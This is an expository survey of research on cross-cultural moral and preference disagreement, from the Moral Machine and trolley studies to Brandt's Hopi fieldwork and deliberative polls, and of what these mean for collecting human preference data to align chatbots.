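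When there were only two options, 87.7% of respondents chose to save women, but when equal treatment was added as a third, 97.9% chose it. If people with no preference flipped a fair coin, as in the model of Saravanan and colleagues, the two-option result would mean that at most 24.6% had no preference. Most people who want equal treatment evidently lean the same way when they have to choose.

Forced choices can therefore show how people break ties when they would rather not discriminate. The Southern cluster's stronger preference for saving women may be a difference in how people break ties. Bigman and Gray surveyed only two Western countries, so we can't tell from their results whether people in the Southern cluster would also choose equal treatment.

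In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, the creators of the Moral Machine object to the wording of the options. The first two were described as killing one group to save the other, but the third only as treating lives equally. They say equal treatment could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But on half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Participants in the two studies came from different online panels, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

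The reply also reports data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who used sliders to state how much each feature should matter. Placing a slider in the middle meant equal treatment.

| Feature | Moral Machine dilemmas | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Strong preference for the young | About 80% chose equal treatment | Most common answer favoured the young |
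| Gender | Weak preference for women | 97.9% chose equal treatment | Most common answer was equal treatment |
| Social status | Preference for higher status | 84.7% chose equal treatment (second study) | Most common answer was equal treatment |

The slider results support Bigman and Gray's point for gender and status. The main disagreement is about age. But each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, so someone who had mostly saved the young found the age slider already on that side. The pattern was similar among people who moved a given slider, but they may have stopped short of where they would have put it from a neutral start. Starting the sliders in the middle for a random half of a representative sample would show how much the starting position mattered.

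Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans to choose between two cars. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die. The other also used personal features, such as age and gender. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. This question is more relevant to someone writing the rules for a car than the question of whom to save in a particular crash.

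### Which moral patterns recur

A result that holds in many countries is less likely to be a quirk of one sample. Researchers have looked for such results using the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In Switch, a bystander can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In Loop, he can also divert it toward one person, but that person's body stops the trolley. In Footbridge, he has to push a large man in front of it.

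The Moral Machine site offered these three cases in a separate section. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed responses from 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The sample was again self-selected, and an estimated third of participants were young, college-educated men. We can therefore be more confident that the order is widespread than that any country's percentages represent its population.

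The percentages varied a lot from country to country. Earlier studies had found that people in China or Japan accepted the sacrifice less often than Americans did. The larger dataset confirmed this gap, but comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West, because the United States was among the most accepting Western countries and China and Japan were among the least accepting Eastern ones.

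Awad and colleagues used sample size to judge which variation was noise. The gap between Switch and Loop varied widely among countries with few participants but was about the same in countries with many, as we would expect if the true gap were similar everywhere. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied at least as much among the larger samples as among the smaller ones, so chance can't explain that variation. Cultural differences or differences in who visited the site could explain it.

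Small samples had made some countries look like exceptions in earlier work. Many Labs 2, a replication project, found the usual order, with more people accepting the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, in 17 of 19 countries. The other two showed the opposite order, but neither reversal was statistically significant, and those two countries had a median of 39 people per case. If 81% of a population accept the sacrifice in Switch and 72% accept it in Loop, two separate samples of 39 will show the reverse order about one time in six.

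In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested two claims on 27,502 people in 45 countries. One is that people object more to sacrificing someone to save others when it requires physical force. This held in all three clusters of countries. On a nine-point acceptability scale, force lowered ratings by 0.6 points in the Western cluster, 0.9 in the Eastern and 1.1 in the Southern.

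The other claim is that force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. Bago and colleagues found strong evidence for this in the West, but their main analysis was inconclusive in the South and East. This doesn't show that non-Western people judge such cases differently, because the samples there were much smaller than planned. The researchers had aimed for 1,800 usable participants per cluster, and ended up with 2,971 in the West, 690 in the South and 323 in the East.

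They had excluded 81% of the people they recruited, mostly because those people already knew the trolley problem. When they included everyone, they also found strong evidence for the second claim in the Eastern cluster with the trolley version of the dilemma, but results for a speedboat version were still inconclusive outside the West. The dilemmas were originally written for Americans, and 19% of Eastern participants found them confusing, compared with 9% of Western ones. Differences in understanding could therefore explain part of any gap between the clusters.

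*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) reports attempts to replicate 28 psychological findings, including work on trolley problems, with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen replicated by the usual standard of statistical significance. The size of the results depended more on the finding being tested than on the sample or setting, and results differed little between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and others.

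This is some reassurance for researchers who can't sample every country. But such an experiment measures how much people's answers change between two versions of a task. Two countries could show the same change from Switch to Footbridge and still differ by 20 percentage points on both. A developer choosing a default reply needs to know what share of people in each country gives each answer, and Many Labs 2 offers much less reassurance about that.

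### Differences within and between countries

A good sample makes comparisons of levels between countries more credible. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the Global Preferences Survey, a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. In each country, the polling company Gallup drew a nationally representative sample, usually of about 1,000 people. The survey measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness.

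To make the answers comparable, the researchers chose questions whose answers had predicted people's behaviour in experiments with real money, and tested them in 22 countries. Translators put each question into the local language and back again to check its meaning. One question asked people to choose between money today and a larger sum in a year. The researchers scaled the amounts to each country's median household income, because a sum that is trivial in one country can be a month's wages in another.

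Falk and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for 7.0% to 13.5% of the variation among individuals, depending on the preference, and the rest was within countries. The share was lowest for punishing unfairness and highest for patience. Yet when they compared every pair of countries, about 80% of the differences in averages were statistically significant at the 1% level.

Both results can be true because averages of 1,000 people are precise. If countries explain 13.5% of the variation in patience, national averages typically lie about 0.37 standard deviations from the world average, while the sampling error in each is about 0.03. Nationality is also informative about individuals, but less reliable. If one country's average is 0.37 standard deviations above the world average and another's is 0.37 below it, a random person from the first will be more patient than a random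 person from the second about 71% of the time, assuming patience follows a bell curve within each country.

The wording of a question can also change which countries appear to differ. The World Values Survey, another global survey, asks which qualities children should learn at home, and one possible answer is thrift. Across 60 countries, this plausible measure of patience had a correlation of only 0.09 with patience in the Global Preferences Survey, which asks about waiting for money. A ranking of countries by patience therefore depends heavily on which question researchers use. The two surveys' measures of trust agreed better, with a correlation of 0.49.

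### When groups understand a question differently

Translation and pretesting reduce differences in understanding, but researchers also need to test for those that remain. Suppose two groups score a reply to the worried parent for how "helpful" it is. Both would give it 8 out of 10 for information and 4 for comfort. If group A takes "helpful" to mean informative and group B takes it to mean comforting, A will score the reply at 8 and B at 4, even though they agree on both qualities.

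A question has measurement invariance when people with the same underlying judgement give the same answers, on average, whichever group they belong to. A common way to test this is to ask several questions about the same thing and fit a simple equation for each question in each group:

answer = a + b × judgement + noise

Researchers check whether the same questions go together in both groups, then whether the slopes b match, and then whether the starting points a match. If the slopes match but the starting points don't, we can compare differences between replies but not average scores, because one group may give higher scores overall, as a generous rater does compared with a severe one.

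The test can't detect a habit that affects every question equally. If group B adds two points to all its answers, the figures look the same as if B really judged everything more favourably. The usual solution is to assume that some questions work the same way for both groups.

Differential item functioning is a failure of invariance in a single question. To find it, researchers compare people from the two groups who gave similar answers to the other questions. Suppose that among people with the same average score on nine other questions, 70% of group A but only 45% of group B call the cautious reply "helpful". The gap may come from a poor translation, but it may also reflect a real preference that the other nine questions don't cover, such as a dislike of being sent to a doctor. In that case, deleting the question would remove the difference the researchers were looking for.

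The reference-group effect arises when people judge themselves against those around them. If most people in one country save 20% of their income and most people in another save 5%, a typical person in either may honestly describe herself as about average in patience, and the gap between the countries disappears from the answers. Concrete questions, such as choices between stated sums of money, help avoid this.

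The Global Preferences Survey combines such concrete scenarios with self-ratings and other general statements, in proportions that differ from one preference to another.

| Preference | Weight on concrete scenarios | Variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 71% | 13.5% |
| Altruism | 64% | 12.3% |
| Returning favours | 52% | 12.0% |
| Taking risks | 47% | 9.0% |
| Trust | 0% | 8.2% |
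| Punishing unfairness | 0% | 7.0% |

Countries differ more on the preferences that the survey measured more concretely, as we would expect if the reference-group effect hid some differences in the self-ratings. But the survey covers only six preferences, and countries may really differ more in patience than in their readiness to punish. The scenarios may also be less noisy than the self-ratings. A better test would compare countries on concrete and general questions about the same preference.

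Anchoring vignettes address differences in scoring standards by having everyone score the same descriptions. Suppose groups A and B both give a chatbot's reply 6 out of 10. Both groups also score the same reference reply, which A gives 4 and B gives 8. Despite the equal scores for the chatbot's reply, A thinks it is better than the reference reply and B thinks it is worse.

| Method | What it can detect | What it assumes |
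|---|---|---|
| Measurement invariance tests | Questions that relate differently to the underlying judgement | At least some questions work the same way in both groups |
| Tests for differential item functioning | A single question that works differently for similar people | The other questions are a fair basis for matching people |
| Comparing self-ratings with concrete choices | Differences hidden by the reference-group effect | The concrete choice means the same thing in each place |
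| Anchoring vignettes | Different standards for the same score | People apply the same standards to the vignette and the reply, and understand the vignette alike |

The last assumption can fail in the "helpful" example. If the standard reply is informative but cold, A and B will disagree about it for the same reason they disagree about the chatbot's reply. The vignette would then make a difference in what "helpful" means to them look like a difference in standards. Asking separately about information and comfort would be safer.

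### When the replies are too alike

A carefully worded question asked of a representative sample can still miss a difference if the answers offered don't reflect it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the chatbot produces four secular replies, raters can't show which kind they want.

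Suppose that, in a Bradley-Terry model, one person's score for a reply rises by 3 points for each step towards religious language, and another's falls by 3. When two replies are one step apart, the first person chooses the more religious one 95% of the time and the second chooses it 5% of the time. When the replies are equally religious, both people choose each reply 50% of the time, so their choices don't show how they differ. Adding raters wouldn't help, because each rater's weight on religious language is multiplied by a difference of zero.

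Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips, and showed each person 20 of them, each with four replies. They chose three of the replies by hand to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balance between them. The fourth was a language model's default reply.

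The main analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. Each choice was scored 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension, and a person's score was the average across their choices, excluding any default replies they picked.

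People's scores varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model got on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

Some of the variation among people was probably noise. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these two dimensions, or about seven each if divided evenly. If everyone chose at random among the three hand-picked replies, a quarter of people would still score below 0.3 or above 0.7 on a dimension based on seven choices. Splitting each person's choices in half and comparing the two scores would show how much of the variation was persistent.

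The lack of variety in the models' replies is clearer in the sets of options a rater would see. Developers usually produce these sets by sampling, which means running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, only 15% of four-reply sets produced this way contained a reply with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. More randomness did not reliably help, since a model can express the same values in different words.

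These replies are independent. If each has a 4% chance of being traditional, the chance that a set of four contains at least one traditional reply is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Raising this to 60% by the same method would take about 23 replies, which is too many for a rater to compare.

Zhang and colleagues instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked a single model to write all four replies at once and to make them represent diverse values, so the model could take its earlier replies into account when writing the next one. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%, although the instructions named neither kind.

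They then tested whether the more varied sets made preferences easier to learn. They used opening messages from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the reply closest to a given value, such as tradition. With ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, training on these choices barely moved a model towards that value. With negatively correlated sampling from one model, fine-tuned models beat the original in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

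GPT-4o also judged those comparisons. It had agreed with human labels on 86% of a test set for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival one. Using the same judge throughout makes the comparison between sampling methods fair, but a trained model could score well partly by learning the judge's quirks, such as treating any mention of family as traditional. The experiment shows that a consistent preference along these two dimensions is easier to learn from varied replies, though it doesn't test how much better the models would predict real people's choices, which are less consistent.

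Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two dimensions can't cover all human values, but they chose these two because a dataset that misses such well-known differences is likely to miss others. The instruction to represent diverse values may also do little to vary the humour, length or warmth of replies. It can also introduce values unrelated to the request, which may be why raters in the resulting dataset, Community Alignment, often rejected replies about sustainability.

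That dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared requests, so researchers can compare countries by averaging over many requests. Because the replies were designed to vary more, a lack of disagreement in this dataset is better evidence of agreement than in most others.

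### When the format changes the answer

People can rank even the same two options in opposite orders, depending on whether they judge them separately or together. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, compared directly killing one person to save many others with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the actions separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they saw both together. The reversal also appeared when each person made both kinds of judgement, so it did not come from a difference between samples.

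One likely explanation is that the number of people saved is hard to judge on its own but easy to compare. Landy and colleagues found further reversals when they compared choices or ratings with "matching", in which people adjust one option until it seems as good as the other. Their six studies, with 719 people, suggest that people partly construct their moral judgements in response to the task.

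The same two replies could rank in opposite orders depending on whether people rate each one separately or choose between them side by side. If one team collected ratings in Brazil and another collected choices in India, the reversal would look like a difference between Brazilians and Indians. Using one format everywhere avoids this mistake, but the result may hold only for that format. Researchers can use both formats in every country and check whether the countries differ in the same way with both.

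The training raters receive can also vary between groups. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gets 50 points for reaching its goal. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, which can sensibly be done in at least two ways. A rater can add up the points each vehicle has earned so far, or judge how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones. A vehicle that has collected more coins but driven away from the goal might win only by the first method.

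The researchers trained ten people to use the first method and ten to use the second. Both groups followed their assigned method more closely than an untrained group, even though everyone knew the same scoring rules. Showing the relevant total beside each path also changed people's choices, even without any instruction to use it. When people moved to a different game after training, only the first method carried over. The second method took more effort to calculate, and people trained in it reported more trouble concentrating.

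Raters at two companies could disagree because they were trained differently, even if they wanted the same outcome. Their answers might be stable, so asking them again would not reveal the cause. Giving a random half of each company's raters the other company's instructions would reveal it, because if training caused the disagreement, answers would differ by instructions rather than by company.

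## Fieldwork and deliberation studies: disagreement over facts or over values

Two groups of raters can follow the same instructions, give stable answers and still disagree only because they hold different factual beliefs, for example about how dangerous a mild fever is. Philosophers have tried for decades to separate such cases from conflicts of value. Their test is whether two people would still disagree if they agreed on all the non-moral facts, reasoned without error and judged the same act. Nobody fully meets these conditions, so researchers approximate them. Some interview people at length to find out what they believe. Others give people new information or a chance to argue, and measure how much disagreement remains.

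### Brandt among the Hopi

In 1939 the psychologist Karl Duncker argued that acts with the same name can mean different things to the people involved. For example, a medieval lender might have charged interest to a hungry neighbour who needed to buy food, while a modern bank charges interest to a business that expects to profit from the loan. Someone who condemns the first and accepts the second may be applying the same principle against exploiting need to both cases. Duncker used the term "situational meaning" for what an act means to people in their own setting.

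The American philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to know whether any moral differences would remain after allowing for such things, and his theory of ethics depended on the answer. Doris and Stich explain in a 2005 essay that Brandt tested moral judgements against the attitudes a person would have if she were impartial, vividly aware of all the relevant facts, and free from abnormal states such as insanity, fatigue or depression. If everybody's attitudes converged under those conditions, the same judgements would be justified for everybody; otherwise, opposite judgements could be justified for different people.

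Anthropologists had described many moral differences between societies, but they had rarely recorded enough about people's religious and other beliefs for Brandt to tell whether those beliefs explained the differences. He therefore did his own fieldwork with the Hopi in the American Southwest and published *Hopi Ethics* in 1954.

In Brandt's best-known case, Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. "Sometimes they get tired and die", one informant told him. "Nobody objects to this." Brandt expected many white Americans to object, so he looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. His informants did not think that animals feel no pain or that they are rewarded after death for what they suffer, and they seemed to regard animals as closer to humans than the average white American did. Having found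 no such belief, Brandt concluded that this was a "basic difference of attitude".

This argument works by elimination, so it depends on how complete Brandt's list of possible beliefs was. He cautioned that the uncertainties of ethnography make confident conclusions difficult. His test also requires vivid awareness, which interviews about beliefs don't measure, since a person can know that a bird feels pain without ever picturing what the bird goes through.

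Many white Americans of the 1950s accepted hunting and rodeos, so the two groups may have differed over this one game rather than over animal suffering in general. Asking both groups about the same dozen practices would show how far the difference extends.

The philosopher John Ladd did similar fieldwork with the Navajo. His 1957 book, *The Structure of a Moral Code*, includes his complete field notes, so readers can compare his interpretation with what his informants told him. On his reading, they mostly defended moral rules by pointing to the trouble that follows from breaking them. These reasons are useful for the test because they include a prediction. A researcher can ask whether stealing would still be wrong if no trouble followed, and the answer shows whether the rule rests on the prediction alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* describe Ladd's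 conclusions about the difficulties disagreement poses as somewhat more optimistic than Brandt's.

### Can outsiders tell what people are judging?

Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1997 that little of philosophical importance follows from work like Brandt's. Drawing on Duncker's idea of situational meaning, she argued that if practices and remarks have meanings peculiar to their culture, we can't be certain that people from two cultures who seem to disagree are talking about the same thing. She thought this difficulty might be "insuperable" for anyone trying to prove that cultures disagree at a basic level. In Brandt's case, a Hopi adult might be judging an ordinary way for children to treat pets, while an American reader is judging an act of cruelty.

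The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* offers two replies to the objection that outsiders can't establish that two cultures disagree about the same act. The first is that careful observation and interviews can tell us a lot about what a practice means to people. The second is that, if the objection holds, outsiders can't establish that the cultures agree about the act either, so philosophers who expect moral views to converge lose their evidence too.

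The second reply doesn't defend Brandt's conclusion, since it would leave the question open. The first is more promising, especially if researchers decide in advance what would count as a difference in meaning. They could describe the children's game without words such as "pet" or "cruel", then ask people from both groups whether the bird suffers, whether the child means it to suffer, what the game is for and, last, whether playing it is wrong. If the groups agreed on the first three questions but not the last, the explanation that they are judging different acts would be much weaker. Survey researchers face a version of this problem when they test a question for measurement invariance. Their tests don't give certainty, but a developer can decide how a chatbot should answer without it.

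### Explaining a disagreement away

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias took up Brandt's project in 2008 with newer evidence. They call a disagreement fundamental if it would remain after both sides had corrected every shortcoming in their knowledge and reasoning. They were challenging moral realists, who think that moral questions have objectively correct answers, and in particular those who expect most disagreement to disappear under such conditions. Fitzpatrick's *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014) lists the explanations that realists use to show that a disagreement is not fundamental, each of which suggests a check.

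| Explanation | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| One principle, different circumstances | Only one of two societies permits infanticide, and only that one faces famine | Ask both about the same circumstances |
| Different beliefs about the facts | Two people disagree about the death penalty because they expect different effects on crime | Ask what each expects, or stipulate the effects |
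| Self-interest | Rich and poor people disagree about taxes | Ask about a case in which neither has a stake |
| Faulty reasoning or too little reflection | Someone has not noticed that two of her judgements conflict | Point out the conflict and ask again |

Doris and Plakias argued that none of these explains a difference Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had found between white men from the American North and South. Nisbett and Cohen attribute the difference to a culture of honour in the South, in which a man who lets an insult pass looks weak. They trace this culture to settlers from herding regions of Britain. Herds are easy to steal, and where the law is weak, a reputation for violence helps protect them.

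In one experiment, the researchers wrote to hundreds of employers across the United States as a hardworking 27-year-old job applicant with a criminal record. Some letters said he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. Others said he had stolen a car when his family needed money. The researchers assessed 112 replies. Southern employers responded more sympathetically to the killing than northern ones did, but there was no regional difference in response to the theft. The theft letter is a useful control because if southern employers were just kinder to strangers or more forgiving of criminals, they should have been kinder to the thief too.

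In the other experiment, an actor bumped into male students at the University of Michigan in a corridor and swore at them. The researchers measured hormones in the students' saliva before and after.

| Average rise | Southern, not insulted | Southern, insulted | Northern, not insulted | Northern, insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortisol (linked to stress) | About 40% | About 85% | About 40% | About 35% |
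| Testosterone (linked to aggression) | About 4% | About 14% | About 4% | About 5% |

Doris and Stich then consider the realists' explanations for the disagreement. The employers had nothing to gain from excusing a stranger's bar fight, so self-interest seems irrelevant. Nobody has shown that southerners reason worse than northerners. Both groups would presumably agree about the facts, including that the applicant had been insulted. Doris and Plakias therefore call the research "one potent counterexample" to the idea that moral views would converge.

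There is good evidence that southerners react more strongly to insults, but the inference from this to a fundamental disagreement is weaker. The hormone results show how students reacted, not what they thought was right. Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, objected that northerners and southerners might agree that the killing was wrong and differ only in how strongly they condemned it or how readily they forgave it. That difference would not by itself be critical.

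The letters did not mention what happens to a man who walks away from an insult, and southerners and northerners may also disagree about that fact. If people around him conclude that they can rob or bully him, fighting back has a practical benefit. Nisbett and Cohen's account of the herders depends on such a benefit. Researchers could ask people in both regions what they expect to happen to a man who ignores an insult, then whether fighting would be justified if ignoring it had no further consequences.

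### The magistrate and the mob

Another of Doris and Plakias's examples comes closer to the ideal test, because the researchers asked about facts as well as morals. Kaiping Peng and colleagues gave Chinese students and American students of European descent a story about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and kill many people. The authorities can't find the murderer, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to think framing him was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to think it was right and to hold the townspeople responsible for his punishment.

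The two groups did not differ significantly when asked whether the innocent man would suffer or whether the riots would cause suffering. This makes it less likely that those beliefs explain the difference in their moral judgments. But the students might still have differed on beliefs the questions didn't cover, such as whether the truth would come out later or whether authorities who frame one man would go on to frame others.

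Fitzpatrick thinks the two groups may agree on more than it seems. By blaming the townspeople, the Chinese students showed concern for the innocent man, and both groups appear to value individual liberty and communal peace. They may differ only in how they weigh the two, which he considers less of a problem for realism. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement (2023)*, a doctoral dissertation, rejects a defence of realism that relies on such shared values. For anyone fitting a preference model, different weights on the same values are still a real difference, and it becomes critical if one group puts enough extra weight on peace to choose a different option.

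Fitzpatrick's main objection applies to all these studies. Psychologists have found that most moral judgements are quick intuitions, and that people often can't give a reason for them. Many realists think moral inquiry is a slower process of comparing intuitions with general principles and revising both until they fit together. A student answering a questionnaire has done little of this. The disagreement might therefore come from too little reflection, or it might survive any amount of it, and we can't tell which from a single round of answers.

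### Accidents and intentions in ten societies

Courts in many countries punish deliberate harm more severely than accidents. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people everywhere also judge deliberate harm more severely. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies that live by hunting and gathering, herding or small-scale farming, and the other two were Los Angeles and a rural community in Ukraine.

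Each participant heard four short stories. In one, a character did something wrong on purpose, and in another, by accident. The other two didn't mention intention, but gave the character either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. The researchers randomly matched these versions with four kinds of wrong: hitting someone, poisoning a well, stealing a bag and breaking a food taboo. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what others would think of the character. Intention and motive had similar effects, so the researchers grouped the four versions into "high intent" and "low intent".

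Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 5. The table shows how many people would call the high-intent version of an act at least "bad" if half would say the same of the low-intent version.

| Story | Odds multiplied by | Share calling the high-intent act at least "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 20 | 95% |
| Poisoning | 7 | 88% |
| Food taboo | 1.5 | 60% |
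| All stories together | 5 | 83% |

Societies differed in how much intent mattered. The researchers estimated a multiplier of about 3 for a society one standard deviation below the average and about 8 for one the same distance above it. Intent had the largest effect in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian community. It had no significant overall effect among Himba herders in Namibia or the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The importance of intent varied most for theft and hardly at all for the food taboo, where it mattered little in any society.

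Each society had only about 32 participants, and about 16 of them heard the high-intent version of any one story. A null result in one society could easily hide a moderate effect. The variation across all ten societies is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on any single sample.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber disputes what the ratings mean. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, he notes that people on Yasawa gave every story nearly the same mild rating, including the one about a poisoned well. They may have thought the proper way to answer was to point to the middle of the scale, and repeating the questions would not reveal such a habit. He also doubts that words such as "bad" and "punishment" have close enough equivalents across the languages for the ratings to be compared. The stolen bag belonged to a stranger, and Yasawans reportedly find it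 more acceptable to steal from expensive resorts than from people in their village.

Clark Barrett conceded in reply that differences in interpretation might explain some or even all of the variation. He defended publishing the results before anyone could explain them, since explanations would take years of further work. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves Moody-Adams's problem unsolved. The study included questions about whether the act was deliberate and how it affected the victim, and analysts can use the answers to check whether people in different places understood the stories the same way. If people on Yasawa also chose the middle of the scale for these questions, Sperber's explanation would look more likely.

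In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argued against dividing societies into those that care about intentions and those that don't. In the 2016 data, differences between societies in how they judged particular stories accounted for about twice as much variation as differences in the overall effect of intent. Every society accepted some excuses for hitting a man, including self-defence, but most differed from Los Angeles in how far they excused an honest mistake.

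A case from Madagascar shows how beliefs about facts can produce such a pattern. In many regions, people believe that incest causes crop failure, accidents and the deaths of children, even if the couple did not know they were related. The whole community then has to make amends. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that the same people understand intention and consider it when judging other wrongs. Someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident apologises and replaces it, while someone who breaks it on purpose faces a village assembly and punishment. Astuti and Bloch argue that people thinking about incest consider both who is to blame and what incest would do to society. Anyone who believed that an innocent mistake could ruin the harvest might also demand a remedy without asking whether it was intended. The disagreement with outsiders is therefore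 at least partly about facts rather than values.

People's judgements can depend on what they have in mind when they answer, as well as on what they believe, so they can change even if nobody has given them a new fact or argued with their values. Barrett and Saxe describe an experiment in which Rita McNamara and colleagues compared Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans. The Yasawans judged accidental harm more harshly than the others did. But when the researchers first prompted people to focus on thoughts rather than actions, the Yasawans' judgements changed more than those of the other groups.

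### Changing what people know

In an information experiment, researchers give a random half of the participants some facts and compare the two halves' answers. In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, bring them together for a few days of moderated discussion and questions to experts, and survey them again. Ideally, a control group answers both surveys without attending.

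In 2019 James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. Many of the widest gaps between the parties narrowed. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. If the voters had been surveyed only before the event, the original gap would have looked like a settled conflict of values.

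Facts alone often change people's views less. In online experiments reported in 2015, Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues gave Americans information about income inequality and taxes. People became much more concerned about inequality, but their views on most taxes and benefits barely changed. Support for the estate tax, however, roughly doubled when people were told how few estates pay it. Many opponents had apparently opposed it partly because they overestimated how many families it affects.

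Disagreement that remains after people receive the facts may not be a difference in values, because they may not believe those facts. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans talk with an AI chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. The chatbot answered each person's own arguments. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That is a large effect for this kind of research, but most of the belief remained.

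Researchers can allow for this by measuring beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose group A thinks that 2% of mild fevers turn serious, group B thinks that 12% do, and their preferences for the direct reply differ by 15 points. A random half of each group then reads a briefing. Among these readers, group A's estimate stays at 2%, group B's falls to 8%, and the preference gap is 9 points.

| | Gap in beliefs | Gap in preferences |
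|---|---|---|
| Without the briefing | 10 points | 15 points |
| With the briefing | 6 points | 9 points |
| If beliefs matched (projected) | 0 | 0 |

Closing 4 points of the gap in beliefs removed 6 points of the gap in preferences. At that rate, closing the other 6 points would remove the remaining 9, leaving no gap for a difference in values to explain. This projection assumes that the relationship is linear and that the briefing affected choices only by changing this one belief. If readers also took the briefing as a hint that experts favour the direct reply, the projection would overstate how much of the gap beliefs explain.

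New information can also reveal an unnoticed difference between groups. Suppose half the people in each of two groups choose the cautious reply, in one group because they fear the fever and in the other because they want a doctor to share the responsibility. A briefing that calms people's fears would change only the first group's answers, and a gap would appear that the original survey had not found.

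People's views may converge during discussion because they have learned something, or because it's awkward to disagree with someone after three days together. Asking them again in private some months later would help to separate these explanations, as would a comparison group that read the briefing papers but didn't meet.

Members of a discussion group also influence each other, so their answers are not independent. If 500 people meet in groups of 12, and group membership explains 10% of the variation in their final answers, they provide only about as much information as 240 people who never met. Having many groups with different moderators averages out the influence of any one moderator. But if everybody reads the same briefing papers, the study has tested only one set of papers, and adding participants can't show how much the results depend on it.

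A difference that remains after a good deliberation has been tested more thoroughly than one found in an ordinary survey, but only against the facts and arguments that came up. To learn whether it is more fundamental, organisers could have several teams with different views each write a version of the briefing papers, then assign the versions to groups at random. If the gap remained whichever version people read, it would be much harder to attribute to one team's choice of facts.

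### What a lasting difference in values would imply

If the disagreement about framing an innocent man remained after every test, a realist, a relativist and someone who seeks only fair terms of cooperation could all accept that result and still draw different conclusions from it. Each conclusion also depends on a premise that no survey can establish.

A realist can hold that at least one side is mistaken, and that the number of people on each side doesn't show which. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, argues that disagreement does not undermine his own strong form of realism. To argue that it does, critics need a claim about how moral truth would become apparent. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes David Wiggins's claim that a truth "will under favourable circumstances command convergence". A realist can reject that claim, or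 accept it and conclude that this particular question has no determinate answer. She may have to become less confident even if she remains a realist. Sarah McGrath argues that a person doesn't know a moral claim to be true if someone else denies it and she has no more reason to think that person wrong than herself.

LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism* gives an example in which members of one community say that female circumcision is wrong and members of another say that it isn't. A relativist can say that both may be right, because each group means wrong by its own standards. The two groups still disagree about how to treat young women, and somebody has to decide. Relativism doesn't require them to leave each other alone, since one community's standards may call for intervention.

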